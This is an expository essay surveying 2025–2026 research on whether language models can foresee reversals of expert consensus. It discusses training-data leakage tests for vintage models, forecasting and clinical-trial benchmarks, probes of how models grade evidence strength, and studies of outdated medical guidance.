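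Removing names and dates from the material also doesn't reliably stop a model from recognising it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the company names, places, dates and numbers from an earnings call, and GPT-4o still identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the correct quarter. Ulcer papers would probably be easier to recognise, because a tester can't ask the question without mentioning the stomach, acid and bacteria.

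### Changing only the date

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) looked for leaks without knowing what the model remembers, by writing pairs of prompts with the same economic figures but different dates. In one pair, US interest rates were 3.0 percent, growth was 3.6 percent and inflation was 3.5 percent. The first prompt was set in May 2005 and the second in February 2030. In both, they told the model to forecast the interest rate a year ahead, using nothing from after May 2002 except those figures.

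A model that follows the instruction should give about the same range of forecasts for both dates. Eliseev and Seleznev sampled 100 forecasts for each prompt and repeated the comparison for 80 quarters and three economic measures. They tested Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and none passed.

One of Kimi-K2's replies shows why reading a model's explanation is a poor substitute for such a test. For the 2005 version, it correctly predicted a rate of 5.0 percent in May 2006. It based the figure on the pace of rate rises in the 1990s and mentioned nothing from after 2002. The match may be due to luck or memory, but a check for later facts in the text would have passed the answer either way. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes a check of that kind. It uses a separate program to admit only claims the program has verified as early enough, on the grounds that models cannot reliably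 date their own knowledge.

A failed fake date test is less conclusive than a mention of Covid-19 in 2019, because a model might treat 2030 differently for reasons unrelated to memory. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by setting the cutoff close to the models' release and moving the forecast date as far as 2035. With some exceptions, the forecasts changed less than they had between the real and fake dates. This supports their reading, but they recommend repeating the check for every new model and prompt.

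The method suits economics better than medicine, because an interest rate of 3 percent could belong to 2005 or 2030, but a set of papers on stomach bacteria can't plausibly be redated to another century.

### Checking a vintage model year by year

For vintage models, the most thorough check so far is HISTORY-EVENT, which Luo and colleagues built from 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 in Wikipedia's timelines. They used it first to measure surprisal, or how improbable a model finds a text:

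surprisal = −log₂ P(text) / length of the text in bytes

Descriptions of events after a model's cutoff should be harder for it to predict than descriptions of earlier ones. Talkie's average surprise rose from 1.14 bits per byte before its cutoff to 1.61 after it, and TypewriterLM's rose from 1.24 to 1.60. The average for Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed fairly flat across the decades. So the cutoffs are broadly real. But these are averages over hundreds of events, so a handful of leaked documents would hardly change them.

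Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. The strict standard required the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question. The relaxed standard required only the detail. The table gives the share of events each model recalled, with the strict figure first.

| Model | Events before its cutoff | Events after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, before fine-tuning | 2.9%, 8.8% | 0.0%, 0.3% |
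| talkie, conversational | 34.5%, 53.3% | 0.0%, 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, fine-tuned on its own questions | 6.2%, 20.3% | 0.1%, 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, fine-tuned | 5.6%, 13.5% | 0.0%, 0.2% |

The figures in the last column are low partly because the models recall events poorly. By the relaxed standard, TypewriterLM recalled only 20.3 percent of the events that its training text should have covered. If it recalled leaked events equally well, its score of 0.6 percent would mean that about 3 percent of later events had leaked into its training text (0.6/20.3). The true share could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents and so is harder to recall, or lower, because the relaxed standard counts some lucky guesses as recall.

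Talkie's leak rate tripled after fine-tuning, but its recall of earlier events rose sixfold. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning made it better at reporting what it had already learned, although the modern models used in fine-tuning may have added some later knowledge. The results also vary between runs. Talkie correctly dated the New Deal to 1933 in an earlier run but had no strict leaks in the final one.

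Even a perfect score on major historical events would be weak evidence about whether a model has later knowledge of ulcers. A tester would need to ask about ulcers specifically, such as whether the model recognises drugs and bacterial names introduced after 1980.

### When scores do not fall after the cutoff

Many researchers look for a fall in a model's scores on material from after its cutoff. A fall suggests that the model had memorised the earlier material. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) shows that a steady score does not mean the test is free of leaked knowledge. The team started from 20,277 mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months and had a language model write 1,643 difficult questions based on their theorems. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from after their cutoffs.

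They then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of similar papers, and this time the scores fell. For papers from an earlier set of test questions, accuracy dropped by 3.8 points for GPT-4o-mini, 5.3 for Llama 3.1 and 3.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On abstracts from their own collection, three other models lost between 0.7 and 2.3 points. The drops are small, but they show that whether scores fall depends on how the tester writes the questions.

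Rewriting the questions may have made them harder to answer from memory, in which case the steady scores are partly good news. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this when they traced which training documents influenced the answers, since the source papers were much harder to identify for the rewritten questions. Rewording would do little to protect an ulcer test, however, because a physics theorem may appear in only one paper, while thousands of documents explain that bacteria cause ulcers, and a modern model can recognise the subject whatever the wording.

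When checks find no leak, a tester can find out whether they would have detected one by creating a leak on purpose. The tester could take two copies of a vintage model, train one on a few dozen later papers about ulcers, and run the same checks on both. If the results are the same for both copies, the checks can't rule out an accidental leak of that size.

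## What have models with real cutoffs anticipated?

Judging by preprints and web searches, nobody has yet run the full test, in which a model with a real cutoff judges an expert consensus that later proved wrong. The nearest evidence comes from small models trained on old text and from current models asked about research published after their training ended. Nearly all of it measures whether a model predicts an event, a paper or a trial result. A model could predict these well and still accept whatever the experts of its day believed.

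### A model trained on Earth-centred astronomy

The closest attempt concerns the old belief that the Sun and planets circle the Earth. In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, De Bernardis (2026) trained a 110-million-parameter model on 2,851 documents from Project Gutenberg, an archive of mostly old books. Filters removed texts about astronomy or science, and passages that mentioned Copernicus, Galileo or the Earth's orbit. De Bernardis then trained a copy of the model further on pre-Copernican astronomy, including Ptolemy's *Almagest*. Each model completed 112 sentence openings 15 times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the completions. One opening was "When Mars, Jupiter, or Saturn seem to reverse their course for a time".

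Of the completions from the model trained only on general text, 8.3 percent mentioned a moving Earth and 4.2 percent plainly asserted that the Earth moves. For the copy trained on old astronomy, the figures were 5.7 and 3.3 percent. Few completions clearly favoured a stationary Earth either (3.3 and 1.9 percent), and about half discussed astronomy without taking a clear position.

De Bernardis reasons that if the filters worked, the models must have arrived at a moving Earth by recombining patterns in the remaining text. A simpler explanation is that some references to modern astronomy got through. The general collection includes fairly recent books, because there was too little premodern text to train on, and a list of forbidden words will miss some references. This would also explain why the model without the old astronomy mentioned a moving Earth more often. A model could also have taken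 the idea from Aristotle and Ptolemy, who both described a moving Earth in order to reject it, and repeated their words without their conclusion.

The completions were also too muddled to count as judgments. Claude rated about 94 percent of them only partly coherent, and one includes the claim that "the whole earth moves on its axis" in a passage about Saturn retiring to the north. To interpret a rate of 4 percent, a tester would need to know how often the same model produces claims about the heavens that no astronomer has ever believed.

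In a second experiment, De Bernardis trained a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same historical astronomy texts. The model then wrote about celestial spheres and epicycles much more often, but the share of answers in this older style that put the Earth at the centre stayed fairly stable. A modern model fine-tuned on the ulcer literature of 1980 might likewise pick up the vocabulary of the time without adopting its beliefs.

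### How surprising talkie finds later events

Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprisal on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Surprisal rose after the 1930 cutoff, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They call this an early attempt and plan to develop better measures of how forecasting improves with larger models and worsens over longer periods.

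A low surprisal does not mean that the model thinks an event likely. The surprisal of a description has roughly two parts:

−log₂ P(text) ≈ −log₂ P(someone writes about this event) − log₂ P(these words | this event)

Neither part is the probability that the event happens, and the second can easily be much larger than the first. A model with a 1930 cutoff might assign a high probability to another European war but a very low one to the name Dwight D. Eisenhower.

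Luo and colleagues measured a rise of nearly half a bit per byte for talkie on their own set of events. For an 80-byte description, that adds about 37 bits, which makes the later text more than 100 billion times less probable. It would be unreasonable to read that ratio as talkie's odds on the events themselves.

Their figures for a modern model support the same conclusion. Llama 3.1's average surprisal rose by 42 percent for events after its 2023 cutoff, and talkie's rose by 41 percent, although Llama's later events span only two years and talkie's span 95. If surprisal measured how far the world had moved from what a model predicted, Llama's rise should have been much smaller. Unfamiliar names and facts probably explain most of both rises, though the sample of events from 2024 and 2025 must be small. A small rise can also be misleading. TimeCapsuleLLM, a vintage model with an 1875 cutoff,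 had the smallest rise (19 percent), but its surprisal for the earlier events was already much higher than talkie's.

Surprisal is more useful for comparing two texts that differ only in the point at issue. BrainBench, a neuroscience test from 2024, paired the abstract of each real study with a copy that reported a different result, and counted the version with the lower surprisal as the model's choice. Models of that time chose the real result in about 81 percent of cases, compared with 63 percent for human experts.

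That method suits ordinary research better than consensus reversals. Most new results fit what researchers already believe, so the less surprising version is usually the true one. In 1983, picking the less surprising version would have meant choosing an abstract that blamed ulcers on acid over one that blamed them on bacteria. Testing whether a model could do better would require pairs built from results that shocked researchers.

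### GPT-1900 and the photoelectric effect

Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis project tested a small vintage model, GPT-1900, on a question about which physicists changed their minds. In 1900 most of them thought light was purely a wave. The photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, later helped persuade them that light also comes in discrete packets. GPT-1900 came close to that idea only occasionally.

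Describing the effect in the prompt gave the model a large hint, because someone who knew the later history had picked that effect from the many observations that puzzled physicists. An occasional good answer is also hard to weigh without knowing how many bad ones a reader had to discard. A fairer test would give the model twenty experimental results known by 1900, most of which the old physics explained well, and ask which one that physics explained worst.

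### Research published after a model's training

Current models read science far better than any vintage model, and their makers need no old text to test them on recent papers. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built a test called CUSP from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. They turned these into four kinds of question. GPT-5.4, which was the best of their six models at picking the right method, had these results on advances from after its cutoff of August 2025:

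| Task | GPT-5.4 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the method behind an advance from a list | 79.2% correct | 25% by guessing |
| Say whether an advance will happen by a given date | 49.1% correct | 57% by always answering "no" |
| Propose a method without a list | 5.04 out of 10 | 3.26 for GPT-4o |
| Say when the advance will be published | 9.5 months too late on average | 35.9 months too late for GPT-4o |

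The other five models were also well above chance at picking the method, but none got more than 52.6 percent of the yes-or-no questions right. One of those questions was whether anyone would show by December 2025 that a new type of opioid drug strengthens the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening their effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no, though someone did show this. It then answered yes to an altered version in which the drug did not strengthen the pain relief.

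A score at chance may be partly due to the questions. On the yes-or-no questions about advances from before its cutoff, GPT-5.4 was right only about 50 percent of the time, even though its training data may have described them. A test that a model fails even when it could have read the answer is a weak measure of its foresight. The reason may be that the true and altered claims differ in details so fine that neither memory nor general knowledge of the field helps much. Careless question-writing is probably not the cause, because people who checked a sample based on 200 advances judged about 94 percent of the yes-or-no questions sound.

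The multiple-choice questions are easier partly because their wording implies that someone succeeded. An equivalent question about ulcers would tell a model with a 1980 cutoff that the acid theory had missed the main cause, then ask it to choose between bacteria, viruses, diet and smoking. The yes-or-no questions are closer to the task of flagging a claim, since the model has to decide whether the claim will hold up.

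Wu and colleagues had a language model score several qualities of the methods that models proposed for the open questions. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the score for specificity rose from 2.9 to 6.2 out of 10, but the score for how well the proposals matched what researchers actually did rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. If warnings about a consensus improved in the same way, they would become more detailed and persuasive much faster than they became accurate. GPT-5.4 is no longer among the leading models, so the level of these scores may be out of date.

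*Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could work out a paper's central idea from the earlier work it cited. For each of 643 recent papers in six fields, a model received the titles and abstracts of the cited works and proposed five hypotheses. Other models then judged whether each hypothesis matched the paper. The seven models, working alone, had match rates between 3.4 and 15.0 percent, depending on the model and the field. The researchers then had the four best models review one another's hypotheses and ran a tournament that picked five of 20 candidates. This raised the average match rate to 36.0 percent.

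Recall does not seem to explain most of that success. On the 236 papers that became public after 22 March 2026, the latest cutoff of any of the models, the rate was still 31.1 percent. The exact rate is less certain because the judges disagreed considerably about the winning hypotheses, and the Claude and GPT judges were more lenient than the other two. Chen and colleagues also picked the four best models using the same papers they then used to test the group.

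Researchers choose most of their references after they have had the idea, so the reference list reveals something about the idea even though the listed papers are older. A model given only the old sightings that Warren and Marshall reviewed in 1983 would see several reports of stomach bacteria together, without having to find them. The 31 percent therefore measures how well models can complete an argument after someone has gathered the relevant papers.

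Other tests have models predict which ideas will succeed, but define success by how people receive them. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 30,000 questions, such as which of four new papers on language processing will get the most citations, and which will win an award. Models also had to predict what researchers would work on next and how well AI systems would score on benchmarks. The models worked offline from a fixed collection of earlier evidence. Exploring it with software tools helped a great deal on some tasks and little on others. The fixed collection prevents models from looking up later documents during the test, but it doesn't keep those documents out of their training data.

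Ye and colleagues call citations and awards imperfect proxies for the quality of an idea. These proxies could give the wrong answer in a test of expert error, because a field can reward a mistaken idea. António Egas Moniz won a Nobel Prize in 1949 for the operation that became known as the lobotomy, which doctors later abandoned. A model that had learned what a field rewards would have predicted the prize correctly, but it would also have repeated the experts' mistake by rating the operation highly.

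False predictions are harder to count than true ones. *Hakken* (2026) describes a system that predicts links between scientific concepts. When its developers tested it on past literature, they could count the later discoveries it had predicted and those it had missed, but they could not reliably count its false alarms. A predicted link that nobody has reported may be wrong, or it may not have been discovered yet.

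### Whether models know what a drug does

Clinical trials are a closer match to the medical reversals, because each trial tests a belief about a treatment. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, collected 9,996 comparisons of treated and control groups from 7,207 trials in the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov. The main test used 878 of these comparisons, from trials that posted results in 2023 or later and counted how many patients had a certain outcome. The models read each trial's registered plan and predicted the difference between the groups.

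A model can do fairly well at this while knowing nothing about the drug, because the disease, the outcome and the type of control group already narrow down the likely result. Koyun therefore ran each model twice, with the drug named and with it hidden, and calculated

skill from knowing the drug = 1 − (squared error with the drug named ÷ squared error with it hidden)

A skill score of 0 means that knowing the drug's name did not help. Claude Sonnet 5 removed 46 percent of the error of a constant guess when the drug was hidden and 57 percent when it was named. That left 54 and 43 percent of the error, so its skill score was 1 − 0.43/0.54, or 0.20.

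| Forecaster | Comparisons | Skill from knowing the drug (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | All 878 | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | All 878 | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | All 878 | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 217 from after its cutoff | 0.01 (−0.10 to 0.12) |
| Program trained only on the registry | All 878 | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |

Sonnet 5 was responding to the treatment itself. When Koyun swapped the treated and control groups in the prompt, the predicted difference changed sign in 86 percent of cases. Replacing the drug with an unrelated one, such as the allergy drug loratadine in trials on heart disease or diabetes, made the predictions worse than hiding its name did. The score of 0.20 may be too low, because with the name hidden, Haiku 4.5 could still guess the drug's class from the rest of the plan 45 percent of the time.

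Sonnet 5 may have learned some of the results in training, since none of the 878 comparisons came from after its cutoff. Koyun could test only Llama on trials from after its cutoff, and its score on them was close to 0. The interval for that score is so wide that Llama may have had no skill or about as much as on the earlier trials. Llama scored 0.09 on the later trials when the prompt also included the group descriptions posted with the results. But those descriptions can hint at the outcome, and the interval for that score also included 0.

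All the language models were overconfident. Ranges that Sonnet 5 gave a 90 percent chance of containing the result contained it only 70 percent of the time. An official who used such a model to overrule specialists would need to discount its stated confidence heavily.

Forecasts of whether a trial will finish have the same problem with memory. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) studied large cancer trials, and every test trial had reached its main completion date before Claude's training cutoff, and all but one before GPT-5.5's. The study also warns that a model can rank trials well but give poor probabilities. About three in four trials finish. In a made-up example with that completion rate, a model that gives a 50 percent chance to every trial that finishes and 10 percent to every trial that does not ranks them perfectly. Its average squared error is 0.190, slightly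 worse than the 0.188 it would get by saying 75 percent every time.

Koyun's method of hiding the drug would also work for a consensus test. A tester could ask a model how likely an expert claim is to be wrong, then ask again with the claim hidden and only its field, date and type of supporting studies shown. If the model gives the same probability both times, its estimate is based on a general pattern, such as that dietary advice often fails. The estimate may be useful, but it would not show that the model had found a flaw in the claim itself.

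### Reading a shift from abstracts

Researchers can use a model to measure how other researchers' views are changing, instead of asking for the model's own view. *Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label, from the abstracts of computer science papers, whether each paper relied on the dominant method, challenged it or reported its limits. The researchers tracked each label's share of papers from quarter to quarter, and counted a signal when a share stayed more than two standard deviations above its early average for two quarters in a row.

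In the first case, Transformers, the design behind current chatbots, replaced recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. The signal came in early 2016, five quarters before the paper that introduced the Transformer. That was 25 quarters before a standard citation index could have shown the change, but 20 of those quarters are the five years of later citations that the index requires. In the second case, deep neural networks replaced hand-designed features in image recognition after a network called AlexNet succeeded in late 2012. The signal came one quarter after AlexNet.

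The 2016 signal is less impressive than its date suggests, because it came from a rise in the share of papers relying on recurrent networks, from an average of about 20 percent in the early years to 62 percent. The shares of papers that challenged recurrent networks or reported their limits never rose enough to count as a signal. So the method detected when the old approach was most popular. Applied to medicine, the same rule would flag any view that was spreading quickly, whether right or wrong. The researchers' comparison topic produced no signal, but the choice of network mattered little in those papers. A better comparison would be a method that spread just as fast and then lasted.

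The image recognition case is more relevant because the share of papers challenging the old method rose first. But a model that noticed this rise would have been following experts who were already changing their minds. Neither case is quite a consensus reversal. Recurrent networks, for example, were a method that a better one replaced, not a false belief.

Ustyuzhanin and colleagues concede that they chose both cases because the shifts were already well known, and that GPT-4o-mini was trained after both shifts. They required it to quote the words in each abstract that supported its label. This makes invented labels less likely, but a model trained on the outcome may still give more weight to sentences that favor the winning method. They suggest repeating the work with models saved at successive dates, or on a shift that is still unresolved.

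### From forecasting to doubting a consensus

The small models trained on old text are too weak for their failures to mean much, but they may still help measure what writers of a period took for granted.

The most capable models can follow the papers. One that did not know the outcome might well pick out bacteria as a serious candidate from a list of possible causes of ulcers. But the yes-or-no results from CUSP give little reason to trust the model's prediction of whether the acid theory would fall. Most of these tests require the model to predict a discovery, though some errors can be found without predicting anything. In 1977, for example, a reader could compare the advice on dietary fat with the trials and see that the trials did not support it.

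Testers could also check frontier models against specialists without waiting for a whole consensus to be overturned. They would choose ongoing trials of treatments that guidelines already recommend, record the predictions of both the model and the specialists, and wait for the results. The main obstacle is finding enough trials. Koyun's 217 later comparisons gave a margin of error of about 0.11 either way, and halving it would take roughly four times as many, or about 870. The registry took more than three and a half years, from January 2023 to September 2026, to supply that many comparisons of the same kind, and probably only a minority of them tested treatments that doctors already recommended.

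## Can models weigh evidence apart from what experts say?

To doubt a weak consensus, a model has to notice that the evidence supports it less than the experts' confidence implies. A reader of the early diet trials could have done this in 1977. Researchers can test current models for this skill without a historical cutoff, by giving them evidence and checking how much weight they put on it.

A good reader would take experts into account, since they may know of studies the reader has not seen, but would avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a treatment works, and the published trials raise them to 2 to 1. If an expert panel then endorses the treatment based on the same trials, the odds should barely change. A reader who treats the endorsement as new evidence and multiplies the odds by ten ends up at 20 to 1, or about 95 percent, with most of that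 confidence coming from the panel.

*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that the more expertise an endorser had, the more models shifted towards the endorsed answer, even when it was wrong. Models also became more confident when top experts endorsed a wrong answer. Models trained to reason at length before answering were about as susceptible as the rest. Besides resisting wrong endorsements, a model has to tell strong evidence from weak.

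### A probe for the strength of evidence

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested whether models register how well supported a medical claim is, even if they do not report it. The method relies on a probe. As a model processes a sentence, each layer of its network turns every word into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple formula that predicts some property of the sentence from those numbers. If *h* is the list for the last word of a claim, the probe gives each possible grade *k* a score,

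score*ₖ* = *wₖ* · *h* + *bₖ*

which multiplies every number in *h* by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. The grade with the highest score is the prediction. The researcher fits the weights to claims with known grades and then tests the formula on other claims. The language model itself stays unchanged throughout.

The study used 45,134 medical claims from six public sources. For 20,611 of these claims, the strength of the evidence had been graded as high, moderate, low or very low. Tayebi Arasteh fitted probes to 22 openly available models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and separately asked each model to state the grade. The median probe got 47 percent of the test claims right. The grades the models stated were right only 22 percent of the time, slightly worse than random guessing among the four options. The 22 percent figure excludes six models that gave no usable answers.

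The gap overstates the probes' advantage. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 were graded "low", so a program that always answered "low" would have scored 48.5 percent and beaten the median probe. The probes had learned how common each grade was from 14,425 graded claims. The models saw no examples in one version of the test and eight in another, and the eight did not help. It is fairer to compare how well each method ordered the claims from weak to strong. The probe's order had a correlation of 0.34 with the true grades, while the stated grades had a correlation of about zero. So the probe picks up a modest signal that the stated grades lack.

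The grades are also a poor standard for judging the models. About 96 percent of them are for findings from single trials, which a program had rated for risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh graded the best-rated quarter "moderate", the middle half "low" and the rest "very low". One example claim compares the roughness of polished and glazed surfaces. A specialist could not tell from that sentence alone whether the trial was well run, so a model's inability to tell is not a serious failing.

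There are two main possible explanations for why a probe succeeds where the model's own answer fails. The model may have learned which claims have good support but not how to report it. If so, a better prompt or a little fine-tuning might improve its answers, and Tayebi Arasteh concedes that the study's prompts may not have been the best ones. Or the probe may be detecting something that merely tends to accompany good evidence, such as the vocabulary of certain kinds of trial. The study's control tests help to separate these explanations. In the table, a score of 50 means that a method ranks claims no better than chance, and 100 means that it ranks them perfectly.

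| Method | Median ranking score |
|---|---|
| Probe, on claims like those it learned from | 71.8 |
| Counting words and letter sequences, with no language model | 78.9 |
| Probe, within a single source of claims | 59.9 |
| Probe, on medical topics it had not learned from | 58.0 |
| Probe, on a grading system it had not learned from | 52.0 |

The results favour the second explanation. Simple word counts predicted better than the probe, and adding the activations to the word counts made the predictions worse. If the model had a general grasp of evidence strength, the probe should have worked at least partly on a new grading system, but its score fell almost to chance. The probe also worked best on the smallest model, which would be odd if it were measuring medical understanding. This probe used only a linear formula and the last word of each claim, so a more complex one might still find something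 deeper.

Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that the signal is "largely lexical" but describes it as information that models carry and do not express. That is true only in a weak sense, because the sentence itself contains the same information.

A probe that relies on wording is a problem for a test of expert error because the wording comes from the experts. A medical textbook from 1980, for example, would describe the acid theory of ulcers as settled. The probe might rate the theory as well supported because of that language, and the rating would then reflect the specialists' confidence and couldn't be used to check it.

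The claims included 395 medical reversals from a published catalogue. Tayebi Arasteh labelled these reversals false but well supported. They were meant to separate the strength of evidence from truth, and they made up more than three-quarters of the claims graded "high". But that grade was the default for any reversal whose earlier evidence the catalogue had not graded. The wording also reveals the outcome. One entry concerns lockable boxes for storing pesticides, which the World Health Organization had recommended to prevent self-poisoning. It includes the later finding of a trial in Sri Lanka that the boxes had no benefit, followed by the words "This is a reversal". A probe could also recognise these entries by their length, since their median is 130 words, compared with 20 for all the claims.

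The reversals therefore can't show whether a model would have doubted the practice before the trial. To find out, a tester would have to restate each belief as doctors held it at the time and give the model the studies they had then.

### Weighing results one at a time

A more direct test is to show a model some experimental results and measure how its probability estimates change. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, using published data on cancer drugs, genes that cancer cells need to survive, and genetic links to human traits. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. The researchers give the model up to 16 results from related experiments, such as tests of the same drug in other cells, and ask for the probability that the hypothesis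 is true. They withhold the result of the experiment that tested the hypothesis directly.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could tell true hypotheses from false ones fairly well. Given one of each, they would rate the true one higher about 75 and 74 percent of the time, respectively. But their average squared errors were not significantly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50 percent, mainly because their probabilities were too low. The benchmark's design may partly explain this, because exactly half the hypotheses were true and a model that did not know this could reasonably have started lower. When Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from 50 percent, the probabilities became somewhat more accurate, but the models ranked the hypotheses less accurately.

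For judging a consensus, the size of each change of mind matters more than the starting point. Igoe and colleagues measured the weight a model gives to a result as

*w* = log(odds after the result) − log(odds before it)

and compared these weights with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. The comparison gives a slope, β, which is 1 if the changes are the right size on average and below 1 if they are too large. For example, suppose a model has a β of 0.5 and moves from even odds to 4 to 1 after reading a result. The evidence justified odds of only 2 to 1 (4^0.5), or 67 percent instead of 80.

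Every model overreacted. The worst was Qwen3, a smaller open model, answering without reasoning. Its β of 0.13 means its changes were about eight times too large on the log scale. Models also misjudged which results were relevant. In the drug experiments, all of them gave too little weight to other drugs that work the same way as the one in question. Most gave too much weight to summaries of a drug's effect on the whole genome, which bear on the hypothesis only indirectly.

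Igoe and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3 to give accurate probabilities, which helped a great deal. One version's β rose to 0.89. Another version reached an average squared error of 0.177 and ranked hypotheses better than either leading model. When they left one of the three fields out of training, the model's probabilities in that field were still sensible in scale, but it ranked hypotheses there less well. A model trained to weigh evidence about cancer cells might therefore give dietary claims sensible probabilities overall but be poor at identifying which ones to doubt.

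Of the studies discussed here, this is the clearest test of judgment. Some of the hidden results may have been in the models' training data, but tracking how each model's answers changed largely separates its use of new evidence from what it had already learned in training. The evidence was unusually tidy, though. Each result came as a short summary in a standard format, with no flawed method to spot and no expert opinion that contradicted it. In the dietary fat case, by contrast, the hard part was seeing that the trials were small and that most of the men in them already had heart disease.

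Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, came closer to addressing that problem. They gave 24 models the abstracts or full texts of the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked 284 questions about what the studies showed. One question was whether closing a hole in the heart with a device prevents more strokes than drugs do. A model could answer that an outcome was higher, lower or no different, that the effect was uncertain, or that there was too little data.

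DeepSeek V3, the strongest model, matched the reviewers on 62 percent of the questions. Models did better when the reviewers were more certain of the evidence and when more of the studies supported the reviewers' answer. Further training on medical knowledge lowered accuracy. All the models accepted low-quality findings more readily than the reviewers did. A model with this weakness would probably have endorsed magnesium injections for heart attacks in 1990.

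These models are old by now, and newer ones may be more sceptical. But newer models would not fix the scoring, which treats the reviewers' conclusion as correct. A model that noticed a flaw the reviewers had missed would lose a point. The test measures whether models can weigh evidence as well as careful experts do, but a model would have to weigh it better than those experts to flag a bad consensus.

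### Questions about guidance that has changed

Several benchmarks use medical advice that experts have revised, but most of them test memory rather than the ability to spot expert error. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* has 721 multiple-choice questions based on differences between an old and a new version of a guideline. Models remembered current guidelines much better than superseded ones. The researchers also asked whether a model agreed with the old and new versions of a recommendation as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old advice to the new in the right year in only 3.6 percent of cases, and in 78 percent its answers followed no coherent pattern. Search tools raised its accuracy on superseded guidelines from 38 percent to at most 52 percent.

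These are failures of recall. The questions are about what a document recommended, so a model with a perfect memory could answer them all without assessing any studies.

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, also measured recall, using 512 questions on which a Cochrane review had changed its verdict between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Eight models gave the outdated verdict in 32 to 41 percent of their answers. The researchers interpret this as reliance on old knowledge, but a model choosing at random among the three verdicts would give the outdated one a third of the time, so much of it may be ignorance. Few of the changes corrected an expert error. The most common change was from "not enough information" to a definite answer, which is what should happen when new trials come in.

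*Stale-Document Poisoning* instead tests whether a model that can answer a question correctly from memory still does so when given an outdated document. The benchmark covers 317 changes: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. The researchers asked each question first without any document, then with a dated statement of the old recommendation. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers after receiving one outdated document. Four smaller models lost between 17 and 91 percent of their correct answers, depending on the model and the field.

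Part of this effect came from the prompt behind the range of 17 to 91 percent, which told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew. The smaller Llama and Qwen models lost 66 and 75 percent of their correct medical answers with this instruction, compared with 30 and 37 percent with a neutral heading and no such instruction. Even the lower rates are worrying for a model that is meant to question authority, because the document gave only a recommendation and a year, with no supporting studies.

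For 50 of the changes, the researchers kept the old document the same and altered only the date the model was told to assume. The correct answer depended on whether the old advice was still in force on that date. The two largest models, with about 70 billion parameters each, switched answers correctly in only 6 and 7 of the 50 cases. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, they did so in 47 to 50. So these models can use an explicit expiry date but seldom work one out, and a mistaken consensus has no expiry date while experts still believe it.

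The benchmark measures models' recall and their trust in documents, and only its medical cases resemble consensus reversals as defined here. Its best-known legal case is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which had required courts to defer to federal agencies. That decision changed the law, so lawyers who relied on *Chevron* in 2023 were not mistaken about it.

In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old recommendation along with evidence from the new guideline, then checked whether each model's own recommendation reflected the change. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of them, recognised 98.0 percent of 1,709 revisions but fully incorporated only 77.9 percent.

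| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

An answer could fall short of full incorporation by leaving out a minor detail, but the omissions were often serious. Two clinicians checked 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and judged 144 incomplete, including 61 that were clinically wrong. The model had the most trouble when new advice completely replaced the old. It recognised 94.5 percent of these changes but fully incorporated only 41.1 percent. Telling it to prioritise the new evidence made it repeat outdated advice less often but did not clearly increase full incorporation.

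As a test of expert error, this design is limited because the new guideline is also an expert opinion. A model could get a perfect score by adopting whatever the latest panel recommended. The set also contains few reversals. Of the 1,709 revisions, 73 replaced a recommendation and 75 removed one, while the largest group, 541, only added one.

### Recalling a reversal and foreseeing one

To foresee a reversal, a model has to reach the later verdict from the earlier evidence. Nearly all the changes in these benchmarks happened before the models finished training, so the models may have answered correctly by recalling that verdict instead.

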